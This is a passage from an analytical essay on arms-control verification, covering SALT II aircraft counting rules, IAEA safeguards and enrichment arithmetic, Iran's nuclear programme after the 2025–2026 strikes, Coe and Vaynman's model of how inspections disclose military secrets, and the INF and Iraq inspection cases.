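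The Outer Space Treaty faces a similar difficulty. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which could disable many other satellites if it exploded in orbit. They linked the project to Cosmos 2553, which Russia had launched in February 2022, but did not say that it carried a warhead. Russia denied having such a plan and said Cosmos 2553 was testing equipment under radiation.

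The American case relied partly on the satellite's orbit. Officials said it was unusual, about 2,000 kilometres up, where the radiation was too weak for the accelerated testing that Russia described. An unusual orbit can make an innocent explanation less likely, but it cannot show what is inside a satellite. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which added to suspicion but did not prove a violation. Developing such a weapon on the ground would not break the treaty, which forbids only placing it in orbit.

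### Differences made on purpose

States can also agree to make weapons look different, as some researchers now suggest for military AI. SALT II needed visible differences because it set different limits for versions of the same aircraft. It allowed each side 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. At most 1,320 of these could be launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads or bombers carrying cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres. A B-52 with these cruise missiles counted towards both limits, while a B-52 with only bombs counted only towards the overall limit.

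Under the treaty, once one aircraft of a type was equipped with long-range cruise missiles, every aircraft of that type counted as a carrier unless it was visibly different from the equipped ones. A side that left its aircraft ambiguous used up its own allowance, so it had a reason to make the difference clear.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets two detailed standards for telling aircraft apart. The stricter one required *functionally related observable differences*, meaning visible features that show whether an aircraft can perform a given mission, such as the lack of a bomb bay. The other side had to be able to verify these features with its national technical means. The Soviet Union promised that 31 tanker aircraft, which shared a design with one of its heavy bombers, would have such differences.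 The easier standard applied to existing heavy bombers such as the B-52. Versions with and without cruise missiles only had to look different from the outside, even if the difference had no bearing on the mission.

The US Air Force met this standard on one model, the B-52G, by adding *strakelets*, small fairings where the front of the wing meets the body of the plane. GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a plan to equip 105 B-52Gs with cruise missiles and leave another 67 without them. If the two groups had looked alike, all 172 would have counted as carriers. A side at the limit of 1,320 would then have had to give up 67 launchers of multiple-warhead missiles to make room for the extra 67 bombers.

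On the B-52G, the strakelets also held larger air inlets, which cooled equipment that included the systems supporting the cruise missiles. The Air Force planned to add strakelets to 96 newer B-52Hs as well, at a cost of $35 million, or about $365,000 per aircraft. GAO doubted they were needed, because the B-52H did not require the extra cooling and its larger engines already set it apart from other B-52s, as the Soviet Union had recognised during the negotiations. The Air Force also planned to give cruise missiles to every B-52H, so there would be no B-52Hs without the missiles to tell apart from those with them. GAO suggested that a painted or other special marking might be enough, if the planes needed one at all.

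The Air Force was doing this work for SALT II, a treaty the Senate had never approved. Carter and Reagan had both said they would do nothing to jeopardise the treaty as long as the Soviet Union kept to it.

Visible differences could not settle every case. American officials feared that the Soviet Backfire bomber could reach the United States, while Moscow maintained that it was a medium-range aircraft. Inspectors could not tell from the bomber's exterior how far the Soviet Union intended to fly it. The treaty did not count the Backfire as a heavy bomber. Carter instead accepted a Soviet commitment, which FAS reproduces, to build no more than 30 a year.

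## Physical footprint and the choice of what to limit

A uranium enrichment plant's purpose is as unclear from the outside as the Backfire bomber's. Inspectors have still checked civilian nuclear programmes for more than half a century, mainly by tracking nuclear material.

### Why governments count the material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and enrichment raises that share. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr uses uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent, according to Liechtenstein (2026) in *Monitoring cannot proceed while under threat, Iran tells UN nuclear agency*. Plutonium, the other main bomb material, forms inside ordinary reactors, and a chemical plant can separate it from the spent fuel.

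A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody can mine either in usable form. Designing the weapon leaves much less for outsiders to find than producing the material does. A team can do most of the design work in offices and on computers, and its tests of conventional explosives may look like other military research.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly check whether members bound by this ban have diverted nuclear material, which serves as a proxy for the weapon programme that governments worry about.

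The scarcity of the material probably matters at least as much to safeguards as the isolation from other forces that Vaynman and Volpe stress. Even if a state gave inspectors full access, they would achieve little if they had nothing to measure.

### From declaration to inspection

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, start with a declaration. The state reports its nuclear material and sends the agency the design of each plant. It once had to send the design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under modified Code 3.1, a rule the agency's board approved in 1992, it must send the design as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors then compare the plant with the design.

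The next step is material accounting, which resembles a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers, measure some of them, and compare the results with the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. The two rarely match exactly, because every measurement has an error. At a large plant, that error can hide a lot of material. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel. An uncertainty of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms a year, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's standard.

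Seals and cameras help fill this gap. If a seal on a container is intact, inspectors have good reason to believe nobody has removed the contents since their last visit. Cameras record movements while the inspectors are away.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn its nuclear material into a weapon. IAEA training slides give a goal of one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor. The goal is three months if the material is in spent fuel, and a year for material such as low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

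All these steps work best on material the state has declared. The *Additional Protocol*, an agreement the IAEA introduced in 1997, helps inspectors look for undeclared material. States that accept it must provide information on things ordinary safeguards leave out, such as uranium mines. They must also grant *complementary access*, which lets inspectors visit more places, including some where the state has declared no nuclear material. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors used this access at three undeclared locations in Iran, and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at each.

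One gap in IAEA safeguards is deliberate. According to the agency's safeguards glossary, a state may take material out of safeguards for a military use that its agreement allows, such as fuelling a submarine reactor. The state must first make an arrangement with the agency, but inspectors cannot follow the material in the usual way while the submarine is using it.

### How much work one bomb takes

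The IAEA's yardstick is the *significant quantity*: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that this is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often describe it that way. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at its members' expense. The figure is therefore partly a compromise between physics and budgets.

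Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in *separative work units*, or SWU. The formula is

work = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *T* × *V*(*t*) − *F* × *V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x* / (1 − *x*)].

*P*, *T* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and starting uranium, and *p*, *t* and *f* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. A significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 per cent is 27.8 kilograms. The work needed to make it depends heavily on the starting material.

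| Starting uranium | Amount needed | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7% uranium-235) | 6,100 kg | 5,400 SWU |
| Power-reactor fuel (4.5%) | 650 kg | 1,300 SWU |
| Highly enriched (60%) | 49 kg | 60 SWU |

These figures assume that the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the first case, 0.7 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. Most of the effort goes into removing the large amount of uranium-238 at the start, so a state that has made reactor fuel has already done about three-quarters of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium, and one that has reached 60 per cent enrichment has done almost all of it.

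A *gas centrifuge* is a fast-spinning cylinder that pushes the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards its wall. Iran's first model, the IR-1, does roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so making one significant quantity from natural uranium in a year would take about 6,000 machines. They would fill 7,200 square metres, about the size of a football pitch, assuming roughly 1.2 square metres per machine, based on the planned layout of Iran's plant at Natanz. The later IR-6 does perhaps 5 SWU a year, so the same job would take about 1,100 machines and 1,300 square metres. The best European machines do around 100 SWU a year each, so about 54 would be enough.

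A modern centrifuge plant uses around 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. At that rate, the same year's work needs an average of only 31 kilowatts, about as much as 25 American homes use. Cruder machines need several times more, but still not enough to stand out on a national grid.

*Gaseous diffusion*, the older method, forces uranium gas through porous barriers. It uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, or 1.5 megawatts for the same job. Real plants used far more power because they were far bigger. Each barrier separates the two kinds of uranium so slightly that the gas must pass through thousands of stages in a row, which makes a small plant impractical. The main building of the wartime American plant at Oak Ridge was half a mile long. A later French plant at Tricastin could use the output of three nuclear reactors.

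Analysts could misread even a footprint of that size. American analysts found China's diffusion plant at Lanzhou in photographs but thought the main building was too small to produce weapons-grade uranium. They expected China's first bomb, in 1964, to use plutonium, but it used uranium.

Limiting the size of enrichment plants does not neatly separate making fuel from making bombs either. A large power reactor needs about 120,000 SWU a year, 22 times as much as a bomb, so any country that can enrich enough uranium to fuel one reactor could use the same machines to make material for about 20 bombs a year.

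The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 limited Iran's enrichment capacity to far less than a power reactor needs. It allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz. These could do about 4,600 separative work units (SWU) a year, so they would have needed about 14 months to produce a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, from natural uranium. The deal also capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, because starting with that material would have shortened the time. The negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond.

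### Launchers in place of warheads

Limits on missiles rested on a different proxy. SALT I froze the number of launchers, which satellites could count, but what each side feared was the warheads, which sat out of sight inside the missiles' nose cones. The link between the two is

warheads = launchers × warheads per launcher.

By 1972 the United States was deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads. It later put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, which added 1,100 warheads to its force without any new silos. The Soviet Union followed with the SS-18, which could carry up to ten warheads, so 308 SS-18 silos could hold up to 3,080.

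A proxy works only while its ratio to the thing it stands for stays steady or changes in ways both sides can see. This condition also applies to limits on centrifuges, whose output per machine has risen many times over, and to proposals to limit AI by the computation used in training.

The SALT I negotiators knew that limits on missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) would be hard to verify. In 1970 Washington proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, with on-site inspections that Moscow was unlikely to accept. Moscow proposed a ban on making and deploying them but not on testing, which it still needed to do because it was behind. Each offer suited the side that made it, and the American armed forces wanted the new missiles. Poor legibility made a ban harder, but neither government seems to have tried very hard to get one.

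Later treaties improved the proxy with *counting rules*, which assign a number to each launcher according to something observable. Under SALT II, once either side had flight-tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards the lower limit for such weapons. The other side could observe these tests because its radars could track the warheads as they separated. START assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, such as ten for the SS-18.

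Negotiators can also choose counting rules that deliberately distort the total. Under START, a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although a B-2 can carry 16 bombs. Negotiators were more lenient towards bombers because the planes take hours to reach their targets, which makes them less useful for a surprise attack. New START kept a similar rule for bombers but counted the actual warheads on missiles. Satellites cannot count those warheads, so inspectors had to visit the bases.

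### A programme outside the accounts

Iraq showed in 1991 that material accounting reveals little about undeclared material. It had a full safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the declared reactor fuel at its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in other buildings at the same centre and at a large plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The IAEA later acknowledged that its system had focused mainly on what states declared.

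Iraq's main method of enriching uranium had an enormous physical footprint. It used *calutrons*, machines with huge magnets that bend a beam of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter ones land in a separate collector. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War, then dropped the method as too expensive, and Western analysts were not looking for it. Iraq also hid some of the signs, such as by running underground power cables to the plant at Tarmiya from a substation several kilometres away. American aircraft bombed the plant in 1991 without knowing what it was. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat, and Iraq resisted them.

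The buildings and magnets left a physical footprint, but it went unrecognised because inspectors had no mandate to search freely and analysts had the wrong idea of what to look for. Iraq's other plan was a more direct test of safeguards. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to have a bomb before inspectors could stop it. The war ended that effort.

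Material can also reveal undeclared work. In 1992 North Korea told inspectors it had separated plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples contained plutonium of different ages, which meant it had done so several times. Taking such samples requires access, which North Korea had allowed but Iraq had denied at the relevant sites. The Additional Protocol was meant to give inspectors wider access, though it applies only to states that accept it.

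### Plants small enough to hide

Centrifuges make an enrichment plant much easier to hide. An Iranian exile group revealed the Natanz plant in 2002. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building another at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. With IR-1 centrifuges, it could have done about 2,700 separative work units (SWU) a year. That is only about 2 per cent of what a power reactor needs, but enough to turn reactor fuel into material for two bombs. In this case the footprint did help to show the purpose, because the plant was far too small to make sense as a fuel factory.

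Western intelligence agencies found Fordow before it started operating, but they may not find every such plant. In 2020, Iran announced a centrifuge assembly plant at a site dug under a mountain near Natanz. Analysts cited by the Institute for the Study of War (2025) estimated that its halls were 260 to 330 feet underground and thought it might instead hold a small enrichment plant. The IAEA had never inspected it. Satellites can track the digging but cannot show what Iran has installed.

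Part of the footprint lies in the supply chain. Centrifuges need strong, precisely made rotors, special motors and materials that few firms sell. Supplier countries therefore keep shared lists of export-controlled equipment, and the Additional Protocol requires states to declare their centrifuge workshops. A state that can make its own parts avoids many of the export controls, and inspectors can then estimate how many machines it has only if they can visit its workshops.

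### Iran after the bombing

Inspectors lost access to Iran's workshops in February 2021, when Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol. They could still visit its declared plants and measure the uranium there. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stock enriched to as much as 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. The stock amounts to about ten and a half significant quantities. As a solid compound, it would take up roughly 130 litres, though Iran would have to divide it among many small containers to prevent a chain reaction.

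On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025).

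The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped their work again.

In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to Iran's bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that in the previous quarter they had inspected only the Bushehr power station. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it had been unable to check Iran's stock for about 17 months.

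Inspectors in Iran have lost *continuity of knowledge*, the unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it. The agency knows that Iran stored some of the highly enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 it reported that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around a tunnel entrance there, but the images could not show whether the vehicles were carrying uranium.

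The agency also does not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The bombing destroyed the largest and most visible part of the programme, but the 60 per cent uranium needs very little further enrichment. About 150 working IR-6 centrifuges could produce enough weapons-grade material from it for one bomb in a month. By the earlier rule of thumb, they would occupy 180 square metres, less than a tennis court, plus space for supporting equipment. The agency cannot estimate how many centrifuges Iran has left because it has not seen the workshops since 2021.

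None of this shows that Iran is building a bomb. The uranium may be buried or damaged, and Iran would still have to turn it into metal and make a weapon. Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but that talks on inspections cannot proceed while America threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It also wants the agency to keep information about its programme confidential. Its top security official has again ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

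The breakdown had political causes as well as physical ones, and better measurements would not have made the agency's board act sooner. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, the board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement through years of poor cooperation on undeclared material. It then repeatedly put off reporting the breach to the UN Security Council, a delay that four Western governments complained about in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

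If Iran reopens its sites, inspectors will have to compare the uranium they find with an estimate from June 2025. Some of the uranium may have leaked from broken containers or be under rubble. A shortfall of one-tenth would be 44 kilograms, slightly more than a significant quantity, and inspectors might not be able to tell whether the bombing had scattered it or someone had taken it.

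## What inspection gives away

Iran's refusal to discuss inspections while under threat of attack makes sense even if Iran is not building a weapon, because inspectors' reports could help an attacker choose targets.

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare in large part because the access needed to verify a limit also helps the inspecting side if the two states later fight or race to arm. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. Most theories instead blame the fear of secret cheating, but a state can nearly always make cheating visible by giving the other side enough access, and inspectors cost little compared with an arms race. The fear of cheating therefore cannot explain by itself why governments go on arming, at a cost of about $2.7 trillion in 2016, when a verified limit would leave both sides better off.

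### When access is too much

In the model, two states repeatedly divide something they both want, such as influence over a region. One of them could build a new weapon, which would let it demand a larger share. The other can offer it a generous share to stay unarmed, or can start a war or an arms race to stop it. An agreement without inspections can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*).

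This is the condition used earlier for battleships, with a discount factor added. The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. As before, λ is the chance that an effort to arm succeeds within one period, τ is the chance of detecting one that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the value the agreement creates, compared with what the two states would have between them after a punishment. The other symbols are new:

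- *W* is the value of everything the cheater will get from then on once it is armed.
- *V* is the value of what it will get if the other side catches and punishes it.
- δ is the discount factor, meaning that a gain of 1 in the next period is worth δ now.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the thing in dispute is worth 1 per period, so that it is worth 10 over all periods. Trying to arm uses up 0.05 per period and has a 30 per cent chance of success, which would give the cheater 8.5. In a conflict each state can expect 4, and the fighting destroys the other 2. Without an agreement the two states will fight, because the one that could arm expects about 6.1 from trying and the other can get 4 by attacking first, which together is more than the slightly less than 10 that peace leaves to share. *V* is therefore 4 and *S* is 2. A state gains by cheating unless the chance of detection, τ, is at least about 0.50.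 If satellites and spies give only a 0.2 chance, an agreement needs inspectors.

If inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, any access that raised the chance of detection above 0.50 would be enough. Coe and Vaynman prove that an agreement providing enough access would then always exist, however dangerous the weapon is and however fast a state can build it. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting side would see an effort to arm as soon as it began and could respond at least as well as if it had never signed.

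Now suppose that the inspectors also learn things of military use, so that each unit added to the chance of detection moves one unit of conflict value from the inspected state to the inspecting one. Raising detection from 0.2 to 0.7 would then change what the two can expect from a conflict from 4 each to 3.5 and 4.5. At some point the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. To prevent this, the two states' alternatives to the agreement must not add up to more than there is to share:

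1 + δ*A* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*N*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

*A* is what the inspecting state can expect from a conflict while its inspectors have access. *N* is what the other state can expect without an agreement, which is 4 here. The condition holds if *A* is at most about 4.7, so inspections can shift no more than about 0.7 units before they become unsafe.

| Conflict value shifted per unit of added detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest safe detection | Agreement possible? |
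|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | No limit | Yes |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.55 | No |

With a shift of 2, deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely give. No workable agreement remains once the shift reaches about 1.6. A larger shift also makes cheating harder to deter, because access strengthens the inspecting state's position. The inspecting state will then concede less under the agreement, which makes a successful effort to arm look better by comparison.

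### What else inspectors would see

Inspection gives away more when a technology is less legible. If a weapon is small or resembles civilian equipment, inspectors must visit more places and look more closely to have the same chance of finding it. Inspection also gives away more when a state uses the technology widely, because the technology is then likely to sit near other things the state wants to hide.

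Vaynman and Volpe describe what inspectors could learn, besides whether a country is complying, if a treaty banned armed drones but allowed unarmed ones. They might find weak points that the banned drones share with permitted military ones. On an airbase they would see whatever else was nearby. In a civilian drone factory they could work out how many military drones the country could make in a war, and which buildings an enemy should bomb to stop production. They might also learn trade secrets, such as the design of a power system. Losing trade secrets was the chemical industry's main worry about inspections. As a technology gets cheaper, armies and companies find more uses for it, so inspections can expose more sensitive information even if the weapon itself does not change.

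Nuclear technology has few uses, which limits what an inspector can learn. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal reactor technology. Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that the officials worried about inspections exposing their armed forces. The officials even saw an advantage in inspections, because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

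How much an inspection reveals depends on where an activity takes place and who runs the site, as well as on integration. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning the material into weapons. Production requires a few large plants, but weapons work is much harder to spot, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. Both activities are specialised, but a base holds many unrelated secrets. This may be why the 2015 deal with Iran gave inspectors close access to reactors and centrifuge plants, but no easy access to bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

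Governments understood early that inspections could give away secrets. In a 1951 estimate that Coe and Vaynman quote, the CIA thought the United States would generally learn more from inspections than the Soviet Union, because Soviet society was so closed, but that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" on atomic research. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica while refusing them at home. That suggests it objected to what inspectors would see rather than to inspection as such, though it also gave up little by keeping weapons out of Antarctica.

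### Armies and aircraft between the wars

The rivalries that Coe and Vaynman examine account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Nobody knows how much of that spending harmless inspections would have prevented. The best evidence that disclosure mattered is what officials wrote to one another at the time.

In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited warships, which they could count from outside, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Conscription gave a country trained soldiers who looked like civilians until the army called them up. Factories could switch from airliners to bombers. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended and the military one began.

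Inspectors could have helped check whether a country's civil aviation concealed an air force. The Allies made such checks in Germany after the First World War, as part of supervising its disarmament on the spot. British and French officials thought the supervision worked, and the British grew worried as the Allies withdrew it during the 1920s. But Germany had lost the war and was in no position to refuse. When France insisted on inspections in any general agreement on land and air forces, Britain opposed them.

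Cabinet papers show that the Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far some British stocks of war material had fallen. Britain could live with this dangerous shortage only as long as other countries did not know about it. In the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had also promised to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French that this promise was worth nothing. The Americans similarly worried that Japan might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

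The British case fits the model only loosely, because the danger in the model is that the inspecting state will exploit what it learns, and Britain was at least as afraid of losing a friendly state's trust. The papers are still good evidence that Britain expected disclosure to do harm, since ministers and officials were writing for each other and had little reason to disguise their motives.

Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for some historians' suggestion that the powers wanted to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Each state tended to call the weapons it relied on defensive. They also point out that the powers could have done without inspectors if they had banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, because any truck or tank would then have been a violation. But every country would have had to give up its trucks and cars.

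### Inspectors at the factory gate

The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a cleaner test, because the weapons stayed much the same between the two rounds while the proposed inspections changed. Satellites could not track the missiles, so in the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it believed the inspectors would look for weaknesses in its other weapons.

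American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own inspection proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might have seen stealth technology, radar and the methods of American arms factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, officials nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA advised doing without on-site inspections. Washington had sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, expecting Moscow to reject them.

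The first round faced obstacles besides inspections. The two sides were far apart on which missiles to give up, and the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators narrowed the inspections to listed sites and the gates of one factory on each side. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had the same first stage and looked alike from outside. If the Americans had opened every canister that left the plant, they would have learned a great deal about the SS-25. American engineers developed CargoScan, an X-ray system that could measure the size of the second stage through the closed canister, which was enough to tell the two missiles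 apart. Some researchers hope to apply the same principle, inspecting only enough to settle a single question, to AI data centres.

The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* notes that the Americans particularly insisted on permanent monitoring at the factories. Up to 30 of their inspectors lived in Votkinsk, a closed city more than 1,000 kilometres inside the Soviet Union, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The first 22 Soviet inspectors reached Utah on 2 July 1988, according to the Federation's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They watched the Hercules plant at Magna, which had made the American Pershing II missile. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes them checking every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile.

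Inspectors also visited the listed sites to check each side's declarations. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans carried out 114 of these inspections in the first 60 days, covering 129 Soviet sites, and the Soviets carried out 31, covering 21 American sites.

The arguments about disclosure continued with CargoScan. Soviet officials complained that it recorded images several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed. The two sides agreed on technical changes that met the Soviet concerns, and the system was running by the end of March 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

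The scanner reduced the harm from disclosure, but Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how great that harm was. In August 1986 Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, told the Politburo that inspections in Europe would expose the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that the resistance to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide such failings. By 1987 the chief Soviet negotiator was offering to let the Americans inside missile factories, although they had asked only to stand at the gates. In the last weeks of the talks, the Americans wanted to keep inspectors away from some of their own sites.

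The two governments were still arguing about disclosure after they had settled the limits, which supports Coe and Vaynman's claim that disclosure was a central issue. The dispute is weaker evidence that the technology determined how damaging disclosure would be, because similar inspections looked dangerous to Akhromeev and harmless to Mikhail Gorbachev, who could also use them to monitor his own generals more closely. This difference fits better with Vaynman's separate argument that agreements tend to follow upheaval in a rival's domestic politics.

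### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. It sent inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and from a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Economic sanctions were to stay in place until Iraq disarmed. Iraq destroyed its weapons but repeatedly obstructed the inspectors. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end weapons programmes that no longer existed.

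Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections because they endangered Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to get his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but a search would also have revealed how his guards protected him. The security office that hid the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal safety. In recordings American forces captured after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces, security offices and similar sites.

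This disclosure was so risky for Iraq mainly because Saddam had given one office two jobs. The weapons technology contributed little to the risk. Using inspectors from an international body did not reduce it either. In principle, such a body can report on compliance and keep everything else confidential, but Iraq had no reason to expect this once American spies had joined the teams.

Coe and Vaynman think that if inspections had not threatened the regime, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive ones and there would have been no war. They argue that inspectors could have settled the matter, and cite the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion and established that the weapons were gone. But that team worked in an occupied country, with captured files and officials to question. Inspectors would have found the job much harder with Saddam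 still in power.

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), a study of why threats between states so often fail, offers a rival explanation. A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will spare it the punishment. Pauly describes an *assurance dilemma*, in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise to withhold punishment less believable. The book's chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, is named for Saddam's description of his choice as sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He increasingly doubted that the United States would ever let the sanctions end.

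Saddam complained as early as August 1991 that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with the records that could have proved it. After that, it tended to admit only what it thought the inspectors already knew, because it feared that revealing anything new would bring more punishment. The Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq refused long-term monitoring until November 1993 because it equated inspectors' presence with continued sanctions.

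Events in 1995 favour Pauly's explanation. In July, after UNSCOM had presented evidence of a biological weapons programme, Iraq admitted to having one but denied putting the agents into weapons. In August Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and a senior figure in the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Within two weeks Iraqi officials had moved boxes of hidden documents to Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. Kamil's defection meant that Iraq could no longer keep its secrets, but it made inspections no safer for Saddam.

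Coe and Vaynman's account fits the following years better. Kamil's revelations had made the inspectors more suspicious, so they began to investigate how Iraq hid things. This led them to the palaces and the security services. Pauly accepts that fear for the regime played some part in this period, especially after October 1998, when Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. But doubts about sanctions mattered too. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, had said that Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes.

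Neither theory explains why Saddam readmitted inspectors in November 2002. *Sanctions with Inspectors* counts this as a failed test of the assurance dilemma, since he had no reason to think that cooperating would save him. His decision fits Coe and Vaynman's theory equally poorly, because inspectors would have been especially useful to an enemy preparing to invade. Saddam may have judged that refusing would make war certain.

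The model also doesn't match the Iraq case, because it assumes that each state knows how much inspections would harm the other. Senior American officials had little idea how much Saddam feared for his safety, and they took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

If disclosure was the main obstacle, better-designed inspections might have prevented the war, because inspectors whom Iraq trusted could have searched the palaces without helping anyone plan a coup. If Saddam mainly doubted that the sanctions would end, no inspection design would have been enough without a believable promise to lift them. Even that promise might have come too late by 2002. In March of that year, eight months before the inspectors returned, President George W. Bush reportedly told a group of senators that the United States was going to remove Saddam.

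## Chemical and biological weapons compared

UNSCOM, the UN commission in Iraq, looked for both chemical and biological weapons and had far more success with the chemical ones. By mid-1994 it had supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq had declared much of this because it had used chemical weapons against Iran and could hardly deny owning them. But it denied having a biological programme, and although inspectors visited Al Hakam in 1991, they could not prove what the plant was for until 1995.

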